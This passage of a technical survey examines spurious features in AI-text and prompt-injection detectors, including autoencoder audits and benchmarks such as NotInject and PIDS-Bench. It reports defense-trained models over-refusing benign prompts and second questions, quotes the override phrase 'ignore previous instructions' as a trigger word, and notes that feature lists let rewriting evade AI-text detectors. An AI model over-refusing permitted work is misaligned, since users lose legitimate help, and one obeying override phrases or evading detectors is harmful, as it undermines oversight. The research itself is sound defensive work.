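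They then listed the most influential features of the fine-tuned detectors, using only descriptions that scored above 0.85. The table shows each feature's mean contribution to the log-odds and the number of training reviews in which it fires.

| Description | Points to | Contribution | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more information or clarification | GPT-4o | +1.00 | 1,400 | 79,922 |
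| Review feedback or decisions | GPT-4o | +0.81 | 229 | 96,612 |
| Double colon after a bold header | GPT-4o | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | +0.52 | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Numbered items such as "(1)" in question sections | Llama | +0.90 | 21 | 27,425 |
| Opening square bracket in a list or string | Llama | +0.61 | 7 | 22,541 |
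| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See", pointing to another passage | Human | −0.84 | 42,744 | 755 |
| "Seem" or "seems", expressing an opinion | Human | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |

Several of these features are extremely narrow. With about 106,000 reviews in each class, the double colon appears in half of the GPT-4o reviews and one in 10,000 human reviews, an odds ratio of roughly 10,000. Such a feature can account for much of a detector's near-perfect score. This does not settle whether a detector should be allowed to use formatting.

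The counts also cast doubt on some descriptions. Nearly every peer review contains feedback, so a feature that fires in only 229 human reviews must respond to something much more specific, even though its description scored 0.87. Human reviewers often use square brackets for citations, so the bracket feature must also depend on a particular context. Its description mentions lists and strings, which are programming terms, so the brackets may be left over from how someone generated or stored the reviews.

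The description "double colon" may also be inaccurate, since the examples that Dugan and colleagues list for this feature, such as a bold "Quality:", have only one colon. An auditor who searched the corpus for double colons might find almost nothing and wrongly dismiss the feature. Reading the texts where a feature fires is safer than relying on its description.

### Split and merged features

An autoencoder may split one property of a text across several features. The word "potential" has at least two features in the GPT-4o review detector, one at layer 7 with a mean contribution of 0.31 and one at layer 17 with a mean contribution of 0.52. Removing the word from a review should deactivate both, so either feature's contribution alone would understate the effect of the edit.

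The general COLING detector has a more confusing case. One feature, described as the phrase "such as", contributes 0.49 toward AI. Another, described as "such as" introducing examples, contributes 1.23 toward human. A third, described as the word "such" in various contexts, contributes 0.30 toward AI. If all three fire at their average strength, their total contribution is 0.44 toward human, which an auditor could not tell from any single entry.

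A feature can also combine unrelated properties. The strongest sign of human writing in the same detector is a feature whose description mentions personal narratives, bracketed punctuation and conversational phrases. The examples include "grave", "closing" and "message us". This description scored 0.88 but gives an auditor no clear property to edit.

### Checking the descriptions with edits

A feature that fires mostly in one class is only associated with the label. The weights show that the logistic regression uses the feature, but not that the property named in its description is responsible for its effect. To test this, Dugan and colleagues sampled 500 human and 500 AI texts from each corpus. For each text, they chose up to 50 active features and had Gemini rewrite the text once per feature, removing only the property described. They then compared the average change in log-odds from removing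 each property with the feature's importance, which is the change from setting its activation to zero.

The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews, depending on the model and the features included, but only 0.36 to 0.62 on COLING. The direction of the effect agreed for 89–99% of the features on reviews and 60–81% on COLING. Part of the difference may come from common COLING features for full stops and sentence boundaries, which an edit can rarely remove without changing the meaning.

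Edits were more predictable for features with better descriptions. Among the GPT-4o review detector's features with description scores above 0.7, the correlation was 0.78 in the lowest-scoring quarter and 0.87 in the highest. The edits to reviews were also fairly precise. For the same features, an edit changed the target feature by 74% of its usual activation on average, and the other active features by 14%.

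A rank correlation ignores the size of the effect, and the predicted and measured sizes often disagreed. Removing one feature for the word "is" from reviews was predicted to raise the log-odds of AI by 0.30, but raised them by 0.91. For all six of the features tested most often in this classifier, the edits raised the log-odds by more than predicted. Gemini's rewriting may itself have added signs of AI writing. Subtracting the effect of a placebo edit by the same model would have helped to separate the effect of the rewriting from that of removing the feature.

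In another test, rewriting whole documents with the list of active features as a guide changed more verdicts than general rewriting did. This suggests the lists cover much of what the classifiers use.

### The new classifier and the original detector can disagree

The contributions and the edits both concern the logistic regression, a new classifier built on the detector's activations. Tests on reviews from other generating models show that it can behave differently from the original detector. The table below gives the share of AI reviews that each classifier caught at a 5% false positive rate. All of the classifiers were trained only on human and Llama reviews.

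| Classifier | Llama | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 100% | 85.4% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 33.9% |
| Features of the fine-tuned detector | 100% | 62.7% | 96.2% | 43.1% | 30.0% |
| Features of the untuned model, adapted autoencoders | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 98.2% | 94.0% |

The logistic regression built from the fine-tuned detector's features misses more than half of the Claude reviews, while the detector catches nearly all of them. The detector must use information that the regression lacks, or combine the features differently. The regression's top features are good candidates to investigate, but they can't establish what the original detector relies on.

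An auditor can test the original directly by running Gemini's edited texts through it. Another option is to remove the feature inside the detector. If dᵢ is the feature's direction, the auditor replaces the activations x with

x′ = x − hᵢdᵢ

at every token and lets the remaining layers compute the verdict. This is called ablation. If the verdict changes, the detector relies on that direction, though the auditor still has to find out which property of the text activates it.

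### Features of AI text in an untuned model

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, had earlier applied the published autoencoders to the untuned Gemma 2 2B. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens of a text and trained a decision-tree classifier on the sums, again using COLING. Layer 16 worked best, and the features did better than the model's raw activations. But they averaged the raw activations instead of summing them, and sums grow with the length of the text, so part of the features' advantage may come from length.

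They then tested features one at a time. Two features, numbered 3608 and 4645, worked across most domains and recent generating models, but did worse than chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0. Other features, such as one for overcomplicated syntax in arXiv abstracts, worked in only one domain. A feature that identified text from GPT-3.5 and its successors was very sensitive to sentence length, so a classifier that uses it may wrongly flag human writing with sentences of similar length.

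Kuznetsov and colleagues associate feature 3608 with excessive complexity and feature 4645 with assertive claims. Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions, links feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and feature 4645 to keywords about diabetes. The disagreement shows how much a description can depend on which texts someone reads and how strongly the feature activates in them.

To support their interpretations, they also changed the features while Gemma was generating text. With A_max as the feature's highest activation in a reference dataset, they replaced the activations x with

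x′ = x + λA_max dᵢ

where λ now sets the strength of the change. GPT-4o then compared the resulting texts. This technique, known as steering, shows what a feature does to Gemma's writing, but a detector need not use the same feature when it classifies someone else's. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) objects that such work finds features of AI authorship by correlation. It proposes a stronger test, which is to copy the values of a few neurons into the activations of a human text and see whether the prediction changes to AI.

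### Switching off neurons that respond to topic

Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, intervene on a detector's own neurons. They call a neuron confounding if it carries information about the dataset, such as the topic, rather than about who wrote the text. They trained a BERT detector on student essays about two topics, car-free cities and distance learning, and looked for confounding neurons among the 36,864 in the middle of its feed-forward layers.

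They began by listing words typical of each topic. They then used integrated gradients to measure each neuron's importance on those words, separately for human and AI essays. They kept the neurons that ranked high in both groups, since a neuron that matters for topic words regardless of who wrote them probably tracks the topic. Finally, they set these neurons' activations to zero without retraining.

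Switching off around 20 neurons improved the detector's accuracy by up to 6.9%, and the best gain on each of the five test sets (essays on other topics and four other corpora) was at least 1.7%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Removing two neurons stopped essays from clustering by topic in a plot of the detector's final representations.

The method depends on topic and label being separable. When Borile and Abrate used an algorithm to find topics, some topics contained almost only human essays or almost only AI essays. Removing the neurons for those topics lowered accuracy by 1.7% to 5.2%, whereas removing the neurons for topics with a balanced mix raised it by 0.5% to 1.4%. The neurons for unbalanced topics probably also carried information about authorship.

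A gain in accuracy after removing neurons is weak evidence about what those neurons represent. When Borile and Abrate ranked the neurons another way, they could remove about 30% of them and improve accuracy on other corpora by a similar amount, although so many neurons are unlikely to have encoded only topic. Removing neurons may also just shift the scores to suit the existing threshold. Comparing AUROC before and after removal would show whether this happened. The method starts from topic words, so it can miss neurons that respond to sentence length or formatting.

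### Whether simpler methods find the same features

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add anything to ordinary classifiers trained on the same activations. They used Gemma 2 9B and 113 classification datasets, one of which contained human and ChatGPT texts. A single SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The classifiers used only the activations at the last token, so the researchers checked how the texts ended and found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space.

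A logistic regression on the raw activations revealed the same shortcut. When run on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The shortcut matters especially for a classifier that reads only the last token. A detector that combines information from the whole text may give the final character little weight. An auditor could test this by deleting trailing spaces and adding or removing the last full stop.

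The autoencoders rarely improved accuracy either. A classifier trained on SAE features beat the ordinary ones on only about 2% of the datasets. Reading features from every token raised this to 19.6% in a sample of 60 datasets, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers could also use every token. In two of three tasks where the test data differed from the training data, removing features that a language model labelled irrelevant raised AUROC by 2 to 5 points. This recovered only a small part of the drop in AUROC on the differing test data, so spurious features were probably not the main cause.

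Counting could also have found some of the features in the peer-review audit. "Thorough" and "potential" are single words, and a colon after a bold header would rank high in any list of n-grams that kept punctuation and formatting marks. An autoencoder is more likely to help with a feature such as questions asking for clarification, because reviewers can phrase these in many ways and an n-gram ranking would scatter them over many entries. Dugan and colleagues compared the accuracy of their classifiers with that of countable style features, but that comparison doesn't show how many of the suspect features an auditor would have missed by counting.

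## Trigger words in prompt-attack detectors

Prompt-attack detectors are especially likely to rely on spurious words because attacks repeat a few stock phrases. "Ignore previous instructions" and its variants are very common in public collections of attacks but rare in the everyday requests usually used as benign training text. A detector can therefore learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack, and then flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

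As with negation in MultiNLI, the training loss does little to prevent this. The training set in *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) contains 15,666 attacks and 61,089 benign texts, mostly from public datasets. Suppose "ignore" appears in 20% of the attacks and 0.1% of the benign texts. About 98% of the texts with the word would be attacks, and a detector that flagged all of them would wrongly flag only 61 benign texts, or 0.08% of the training set.

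A word such as "ignore" is partly related to the label's meaning, unlike a double space in an abstract, because many attacks tell the model to ignore its instructions. The detector has to distinguish text that gives this order from text that uses the same words for something else. Li and Liu argue that detecting injections depends on both meaning and surface patterns, which makes spurious correlations more likely than in tasks that depend on meaning alone.

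### Building a benign test from attack words

Li and Liu created NotInject, a set of 339 benign prompts containing words typical of attacks, to measure over-defense. They also trained a detector, InjecGuard, which they renamed PIGuard in the later conference version of the paper (*PIGuard*; Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

To find the trigger words, they counted how often each word appeared in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign requests. They ranked the words by frequency in each collection, with the most frequent word first, and took the difference between the two ranks:

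Δr(w) = R_benign(w) − R_attack(w)

If "ignore" were the 50th most common word in the attacks and the 3,000th in the benign requests, its score would be 2,950. This difference in ranks is a cruder measure than the association scores described earlier. Far down a frequency list, a few extra occurrences can move a word by thousands of places, while a word ranked 10th in the attacks and 100th in the benign requests scores only 90, even though it is much rarer in the benign requests.

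The raw list therefore needed cleaning. Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each word was especially frequent in attacks, and three people with security expertise then rated the words that remained. Li and Liu kept the words with an average rating above 3 and used 113 of them. GPT-4o-mini generated 113 benign sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, including everyday questions, programming queries, creative tasks and prompts in other languages. The same model checked the sentences for possible injections, and people reviewed all of them.

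The table shows the percentage of inputs that each system classified correctly. The ordinary benign prompts and the attacks come from other benchmarks.

| System | NotInject | Ordinary benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 5.3 | 34.1 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 5.6 | 34.6 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
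| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 86.7 | 90.8 | 79.1 |
| PIGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

PromptGuard classified only three of the 339 NotInject prompts as benign. However, PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops also flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary benign prompts, so trigger words can explain only part of their errors. ProtectAIv2 is clearer evidence of reliance on trigger words, because it classified most ordinary prompts correctly but flagged 147 of the NotInject prompts.

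Li and Liu compare the detector's 56.6% on NotInject with the 50% expected from random guessing. That baseline means little because every NotInject prompt is benign, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 comes close to 100% but misses most attacks. A NotInject score is therefore informative only alongside the share of attacks the detector catches.

### Finding biased tokens and retraining

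Li and Liu's retraining method starts from the trained detector instead of a list of suspicious words. They feed the detector every token in its tokenizer's vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so they consider a token biased if the detector flags it. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 benign texts using random combinations of one, two or three biased tokens. Li and Liu add these texts to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

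This search tests the detector directly, and it can find words that an auditor might not have suspected. But a token that the detector flags in isolation may have no effect in a sentence, as Gardner and colleagues cautioned about their own one-word tests. The search can also miss a phrase that triggers the detector when none of its tokens does so alone.

| Training data | NotInject | Ordinary benign prompts | Attacks |
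|---|---|---|---|
| Basic dataset | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With added attack formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With added formats and biased-token texts | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The added formats were 435 generated examples, such as injections in emails and spreadsheets. They improved results on attacks and ordinary benign prompts, but the detector wrongly flagged 37 more NotInject prompts. Adding the biased-token texts more than reversed this increase without reducing the share of attacks caught.

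The improvement on NotInject may overstate the benefit. Li and Liu generated the test and the new training texts with the same language model, prompt and pattern of one to three trigger words, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise this kind of sentence as benign. But accuracy on ordinary benign prompts also rose by 4.4 points, so the training probably had some wider benefit.

In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in safeguard models, which separate harmful prompts from safe ones. These models often rely too much on keywords associated with the labels in the training data. Their performance drops significantly when the distribution of keywords shifts, for example if a word found mainly in harmful training prompts became common in safe ones. Tasawong and colleagues add that a model must learn the features that really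 indicate harm as well as rely less on the shortcut.

Li and Liu applied an existing method for reducing shortcuts to the detector trained without the biased-token texts. This raised NotInject accuracy from 64.3% to 86.7%, almost as much as their own method did. But the share of attacks caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%, so much of the improvement may have come from flagging fewer texts overall.

### Removing the trigger words from the same prompts

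To show that a trigger word caused a wrong flag on a NotInject prompt, the auditor has to compare the detector's verdicts on the prompt with and without the word.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for five detectors, using the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words each. The table shows the percentage of prompts each detector flagged.

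| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts | NotInject, three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Fmops | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

They conclude that inserting a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. The figure appears to come from the 49.4-point gap between the first two columns for LakeraGuard. But those columns compare different prompts, and the NotInject prompts contain three trigger words each. The last two columns are better evidence, and they show that the words have an effect of between 0.9 and about 30 points.

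Removing the words eliminates about three quarters of the gap for ProtectAIv2 but less than a quarter for LakeraGuard, so most of LakeraGuard's gap must have another cause. GPT-4o-mini's style or the subject matter may have set off the detector, or the deletions may have left sentences odd enough to flag. Removing three other words from each prompt as a control would show how much the deletions themselves matter. Li and colleagues describe a similar control for insertion, using a neutral technical term of about the same length, but their tables give no figures for it.

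LakeraGuard's results also show that a commercial service's score can go out of date. In Li and Liu's test, it wrongly flagged 42 of 339 prompts. In the later test, it flagged 66 of the 113 prompts with three trigger words, more than its earlier total, so the service or its settings must have been different. Meta's PromptGuard made fewer false alarms in its later version. The first version flagged nearly every NotInject prompt, while PromptGuard2 flagged only 11.5% of the hardest third.

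The choice of words also limits which spurious features NotInject can detect. Li and Liu removed words that seemed unrelated to attacks, but an accidental association with an unrelated word is the clearest kind of spurious feature. If the attacks in a training corpus happened to contain "kindly" more often than the benign texts, Li and Liu would probably have removed the word, and a detector that relied on it could still pass the test. NotInject also can't isolate the effects of position, formatting or sentence structure. Li and Liu warn that it may underestimate over-defense in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

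### Language models trained to reject attacks

Li and colleagues also studied defenses that fine-tune the language model itself to resist injections. StruQ trains the model to follow instructions in one field of the prompt and prioritize them over text in a separate data field, and SecAlign trains it to prefer desirable responses over undesirable ones. A shortcut in such a model can make it refuse a legitimate task even if no separate detector has flagged anything.

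To test for position effects, they put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions for which they could not extract a valid answer. These questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
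| Mistral | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

Li and colleagues interpret this as a learned tendency to treat later text in a prompt as suspect, since injections in the training data often come after the legitimate instruction. For Llama 3, the prompt format could also explain the result. The second question was in a separate input field, and StruQ trains models to give less weight to instructions in such a field. Failing to answer that question may therefore be what StruQ's developers intended, even though the system prompt asked for both answers.

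The Mistral results are stronger evidence of a position effect, because both questions were in the same field. In another experiment, Li and colleagues put five questions in each prompt. The original Mistral answered at a steady rate across all five, while the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question on. The researchers counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, even if it was empty or badly formatted, so the percentages may overstate how often the models rejected a question.

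The evidence for trigger words is weaker for these models than for separate detectors. Li and colleagues asked each model to judge whether the 113 NotInject prompts were injections. The original Llama 3 flagged 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the counts were 3, 17 and 0. Defense training increased false flags in three of four cases, but only by 6 to 14 prompts. The test also doesn't directly measure how often the models would refuse these requests, because it asked them to classify the prompts rather than answer them.

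Li and colleagues also report that the defenses generalise poorly to new topics, because average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. However, they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. They describe the topic test as using single questions, but five of the six averages match those from the position experiment, apart from rounding. The drop may therefore largely reflect unanswered second questions, and it is not good evidence of a separate topic effect.

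*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models trained to resist attacks refused 25% to 71% of benign content, and attributes this to correlations with trigger words, position and specialised vocabulary in the training data. A false refusal can do more harm when a model works as an agent, because it can disrupt all the later steps of a multi-step task.

### Security questions from public corpora

An auditor can reduce the influence of a hand-picked word list by using prompts that other people wrote. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) took 872 benign prompts from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. They selected prompts about topics such as security, system prompts and model behaviour, without considering whether any detector flagged them. They also curated a separate set of 600 benign prompts designed to resemble attacks. Two annotators independently checked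 whether 200 prompts from the combined set were benign, and agreed on 199.

The researchers then trained three detectors on a separate corpus of attacks and benign prompts. Two were the neural models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, whose figures are averages over five training runs. The third was a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which are counts of words and word pairs, with less weight given to those that occur in many texts.

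| Detector | F1 on held-out data | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Public security prompts flagged | Curated prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

The best detector on the held-out data therefore flagged almost a third of the security-related prompts from public sources. This figure doesn't estimate its false positive rate in everyday use, because most users rarely discuss system prompts. But these prompts may be much closer to normal traffic for a company that runs a security help desk or a tool for AI developers.

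Even a low false positive rate can cause many false alarms when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in 1,000 were an attack, only 7% of DeBERTa's flags would be correct at the threshold chosen on validation data. This calculation uses the ordinary benign prompts, so the proportion would be even lower for a stream of security questions.

DeBERTa's flags depended on sentence structure as well as vocabulary. It flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that assigned a role, set up a fictional situation or ordered a model to run something, compared with 24.7% of the others. The difference persisted among prompts from a single source. A prompt's source also had a smaller effect after controlling for structure. A list of trigger words would therefore have missed part of the problem.

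### Why another threshold doesn't solve the problem

If a detector gave most benign security prompts a score of 0.6 and most attacks 0.95, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove most of the false positives and still catch most attacks. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on each of their three detectors. In every training run, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on the public security prompts. The lowest false positive rates achievable with an F1 above 0.95 averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the logistic regression.

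In one DeBERTa run, the detector gave 62.8% of benign test prompts an attack probability of 0.1 or less, and 32.1% a probability of 0.9 or more. Most of the false positives therefore scored at least 0.9, as did many real attacks. A threshold high enough to stop flagging these benign prompts would miss many of those attacks.

Temperature scaling, which makes the probabilities less extreme, doesn't help either. It divides every log-odds score by the same number, about 2.02 for DeBERTa, so a prompt with a probability of 0.98 gets about 0.87, still well above the 0.5 threshold. The method made the probabilities more accurate on ordinary data, but it didn't change the order of the prompts or the false positive rate at that threshold.

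These results make it unlikely that a badly set threshold caused the errors. If the detectors learned to treat security vocabulary or instruction-like structure as evidence of an attack, we would expect the confident errors that Shire and Kim found. But the threshold tests can't identify which feature the detectors use. Shire and Kim also reformatted some of the benign prompts, for example by adding a prefix that resembled a system prompt, and DeBERTa flagged 81% of the reformatted versions. This result fits the same explanation, but they did not remove individual words from the prompts or examine the neural models' internal features, so they call the explanation a hypothesis.

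The logistic regression offers more direct evidence because its weights are visible. "Tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" all had large weights toward the attack label. Words related to overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the public security prompts. The regression assigned a 0.85 probability of attack to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. These weights explain some of the linear model's errors, but DeBERTa and DistilBERT may rely on other features.

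Very common words, such as "and", "the" and "you", had the highest weights. A list of only suspicious words would omit them, even though their weights may reflect differences in how the two classes of training text were written or collected.

The finding about thresholds applies only to the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained. ProtectAI's public detector flagged just 8.3% of the public security prompts at its default threshold, but its F1 on the held-out data was 0.904. It flagged 41.0% of the curated prompts, so testing on those alone would have made it look much worse on realistic security questions than it was.

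### Training on benign prompts that resemble attacks

A common remedy for over-defense is to add difficult benign examples to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 curated prompts containing security-related language and retrained both neural detectors. None of these prompts appeared in the test sets. The table shows the share of benign test prompts that each detector flagged.

| Test prompts | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
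|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public corpora | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The retraining almost completely fixed the problem on the curated test but made no measurable difference to DeBERTa's errors on the public prompts. DistilBERT improved by 7.1 points on the public prompts, but the results varied too much between the five runs to establish an effect. F1 on the held-out data barely changed, so it did not reveal that the retraining had worked on the curated test but failed on the public prompts.

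The new training examples resembled the curated test prompts more than they did the public ones. The detectors may have learned to recognise that style as benign while still responding to the same words and structures elsewhere. Varying the number of curated examples from 100 to 419 produced no clear trend on the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not test training examples drawn from sources similar to the public corpora, so better-matched examples might still work.

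This result is another reason to be cautious about PIGuard's 87.3% on NotInject. Testing PIGuard on the 872 public prompts would show whether the improvement carries over to them.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also be prompted to classify inputs as attacks or not. It doesn't need training on a corpus that pairs "ignore" with the attack label, so it may be less likely to learn that shortcut. The untuned Llama 3 and Mistral models that Li, Yu and colleagues used as judges flagged only 7.1% and 2.7% of the NotInject prompts with three trigger words.

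Prompting alone doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate, though. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o flagged 13.3% of the benign prompts in NotInject, and Llama 2, an older model, flagged 23.6%. A judge can also get a low rate by rarely flagging anything, so an auditor should also check how many attacks it catches. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that a language model used as a judge shared a blind spot for one kind of attack with three trained detectors.

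Judges are also slower. GPT-4o took about 7.9 seconds per prompt in Li and Liu's tests, roughly 500 times as long as PIGuard. That may be too slow for screening every message, but an auditor could still use a judge to find likely false positives among a few hundred flagged prompts and then check them by hand.

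## Deciding whether a predictive feature is spurious

Suppose removing the line breaks from human abstracts raises a detector's AI score by 10 percentage points, and adding em dashes raises it by the same amount. The evidence of reliance is equally strong for both features, but a detector may have good reason to respond to em dashes and none to respond to line breaks. The edits can't show which response is spurious, because the auditor has to decide beforehand what the detector should ignore. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes such edits as invariance tests, which check whether predictions change with a property that an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant to the label. A changed prediction is an error only if that belief is correct.

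### Uninformative words can still matter

The strict rule of Gardner and colleagues, that no single word should carry information about the label, would make this judgement unnecessary. Eisenstein examines the rule with a toy model of reviews. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective, but the reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. If a number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this preference, then

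P(positive | "pizza") = (1 + α) / 2

With α at 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any of them does not change its sentiment, a property called counterfactual invariance. The correlation between "pizza" and positive sentiment is spurious in the classic sense, and it would reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi.

A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without being predictive on its own. For example, if half the sentences in each class contain a negation, "delicious" is equally common in both classes, because negative reviewers write "wasn't delicious" as often as positive ones write "was delicious". Neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" predicts the sentiment by itself, but replacing either word with its opposite reverses it.

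Real data will rarely be so balanced. If only 10% of the sentences in each class contain a negation, a sentence with "delicious" is positive 90% of the time, even without any flaw in how the data was collected. Eisenstein therefore recommends looking for features that correlate with the label even though changing them wouldn't change the label. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, and he argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness does too. His two criteria also can't explain why researchers object to a classifier's use of negation but not to its use of adjectives, since both affect the sentiment.

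### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) separate irrelevant features from those that a classifier needs but shouldn't use alone. They define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with both would lose the label if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

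The word "Spielberg" in a film review has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. Negation in natural language inference has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. For example, "the differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that the differential compounds over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But many other sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything.

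If removing "not" from a sentence changes the correct label, even a perfect classifier should change its prediction. The auditor therefore has to test whether the classifier predicts contradiction for other sentences just because they contain "not". Such tests need new contexts, which can add other difficulties. On pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on HANS and 93.6% on MultiNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so part of its low score may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than from reliance on overlap.

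One of Joshi and colleagues' artificial tasks shows why deleting a necessary feature can harm a classifier. The label is 1 if either the first two numbers in a sequence match or the sequence contains a 2, but not both. Suppose half of the sequences contain a 2, whether or not the first two numbers match. The presence of a 2 then doesn't help predict the label on its own, but a classifier without that information can do no better than chance.

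They found a similar effect in RoBERTa-large. When they removed most of the information about word overlap from its internal representation, accuracy fell sharply on non-entailment pairs with high overlap. They also added "!!" to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which were neutral. Removing the information about "!!" made no significant difference.

Balancing the training data is less drastic than deleting the feature, but it doesn't remove a necessary feature from the model. After balancing, word overlap was about as easy to read from the representation as before, while "!!" became much harder to read by one of the two measures used. Finding word overlap in a model after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the retraining failed.

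The distinction is useful for prompt-attack detection. Deleting "ignore your previous instructions" may turn an injection into harmless text, so a detector that can't use the phrase would miss real attacks.

Authorship doesn't fit these definitions. Removing "thorough" from an AI-written review doesn't make it human-written, and adding the word to a human review doesn't make it AI-written. Both probabilities are therefore zero for every word, which would make every word irrelevant. The definitions assume that words determine the label, as they do for a review's sentiment, but here the author determines the words. Eisenstein notes that one can instead ask how the text would change if the label were different. For an AI-text detector, this means asking whether a feature would be different if a person had written the text for the same assignment with the same software. Double spaces left by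 a file converter would still be there, but many word choices would probably differ.

### The dispute over formatting

Kantamneni and colleagues judged the full stop at the end of AI texts to be spurious because it is syntactic and unrelated to the content. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* says they recommend removing all formatting features, but their main text doesn't recommend this. The paper itself argues that a formatting quirk found consistently in AI text across contexts may be fair evidence, so auditors should decide case by case.

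A feature's lack of connection to content is a weak reason to exclude it, since authors also differ in style. A better reason to distrust the full stop is that the human texts tended to end in a space. People rarely end an essay with a space on purpose, so the difference probably comes from how someone cut or stored the texts.

Dugan and colleagues found a double colon after a bold header in half of the GPT-4o reviews and almost no human ones. Whether this feature is spurious is harder to decide. Their strongest signs of Llama reviews were other features, which doesn't show that Llama never produces the double colon, but gives no reason to treat it as a general sign of AI writing. GPT-4o may tend to produce it across prompts, or the prompt used to generate the reviews may have caused it. Generating new reviews with several prompts and models would help distinguish these explanations.

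The double colon is also easy to remove with a search and replace. When Gemini rewrote AI texts using the list of active features, 60% to 100% of them were classified as human after three rounds, with fewer than 40% of the tokens edited. A plain request to make the text sound more human succeeded at most 8.7% of the time. These figures are for whole lists of features, not the double colon alone, but they suggest that people who know which features a detector uses can evade it. An honest reviewer who uses the same formatting has no reason to change it.

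The 106,413 human reviews all come from two machine-learning conferences, and only 11 contain the mark. If 5% of reviewers elsewhere used a template with this mark, it would be about 500 times as common in human reviews there. An auditor could reasonably accept the mark as a feature for detecting GPT-4o reviews at these conferences, but doesn't have enough evidence to use it against reviewers elsewhere.

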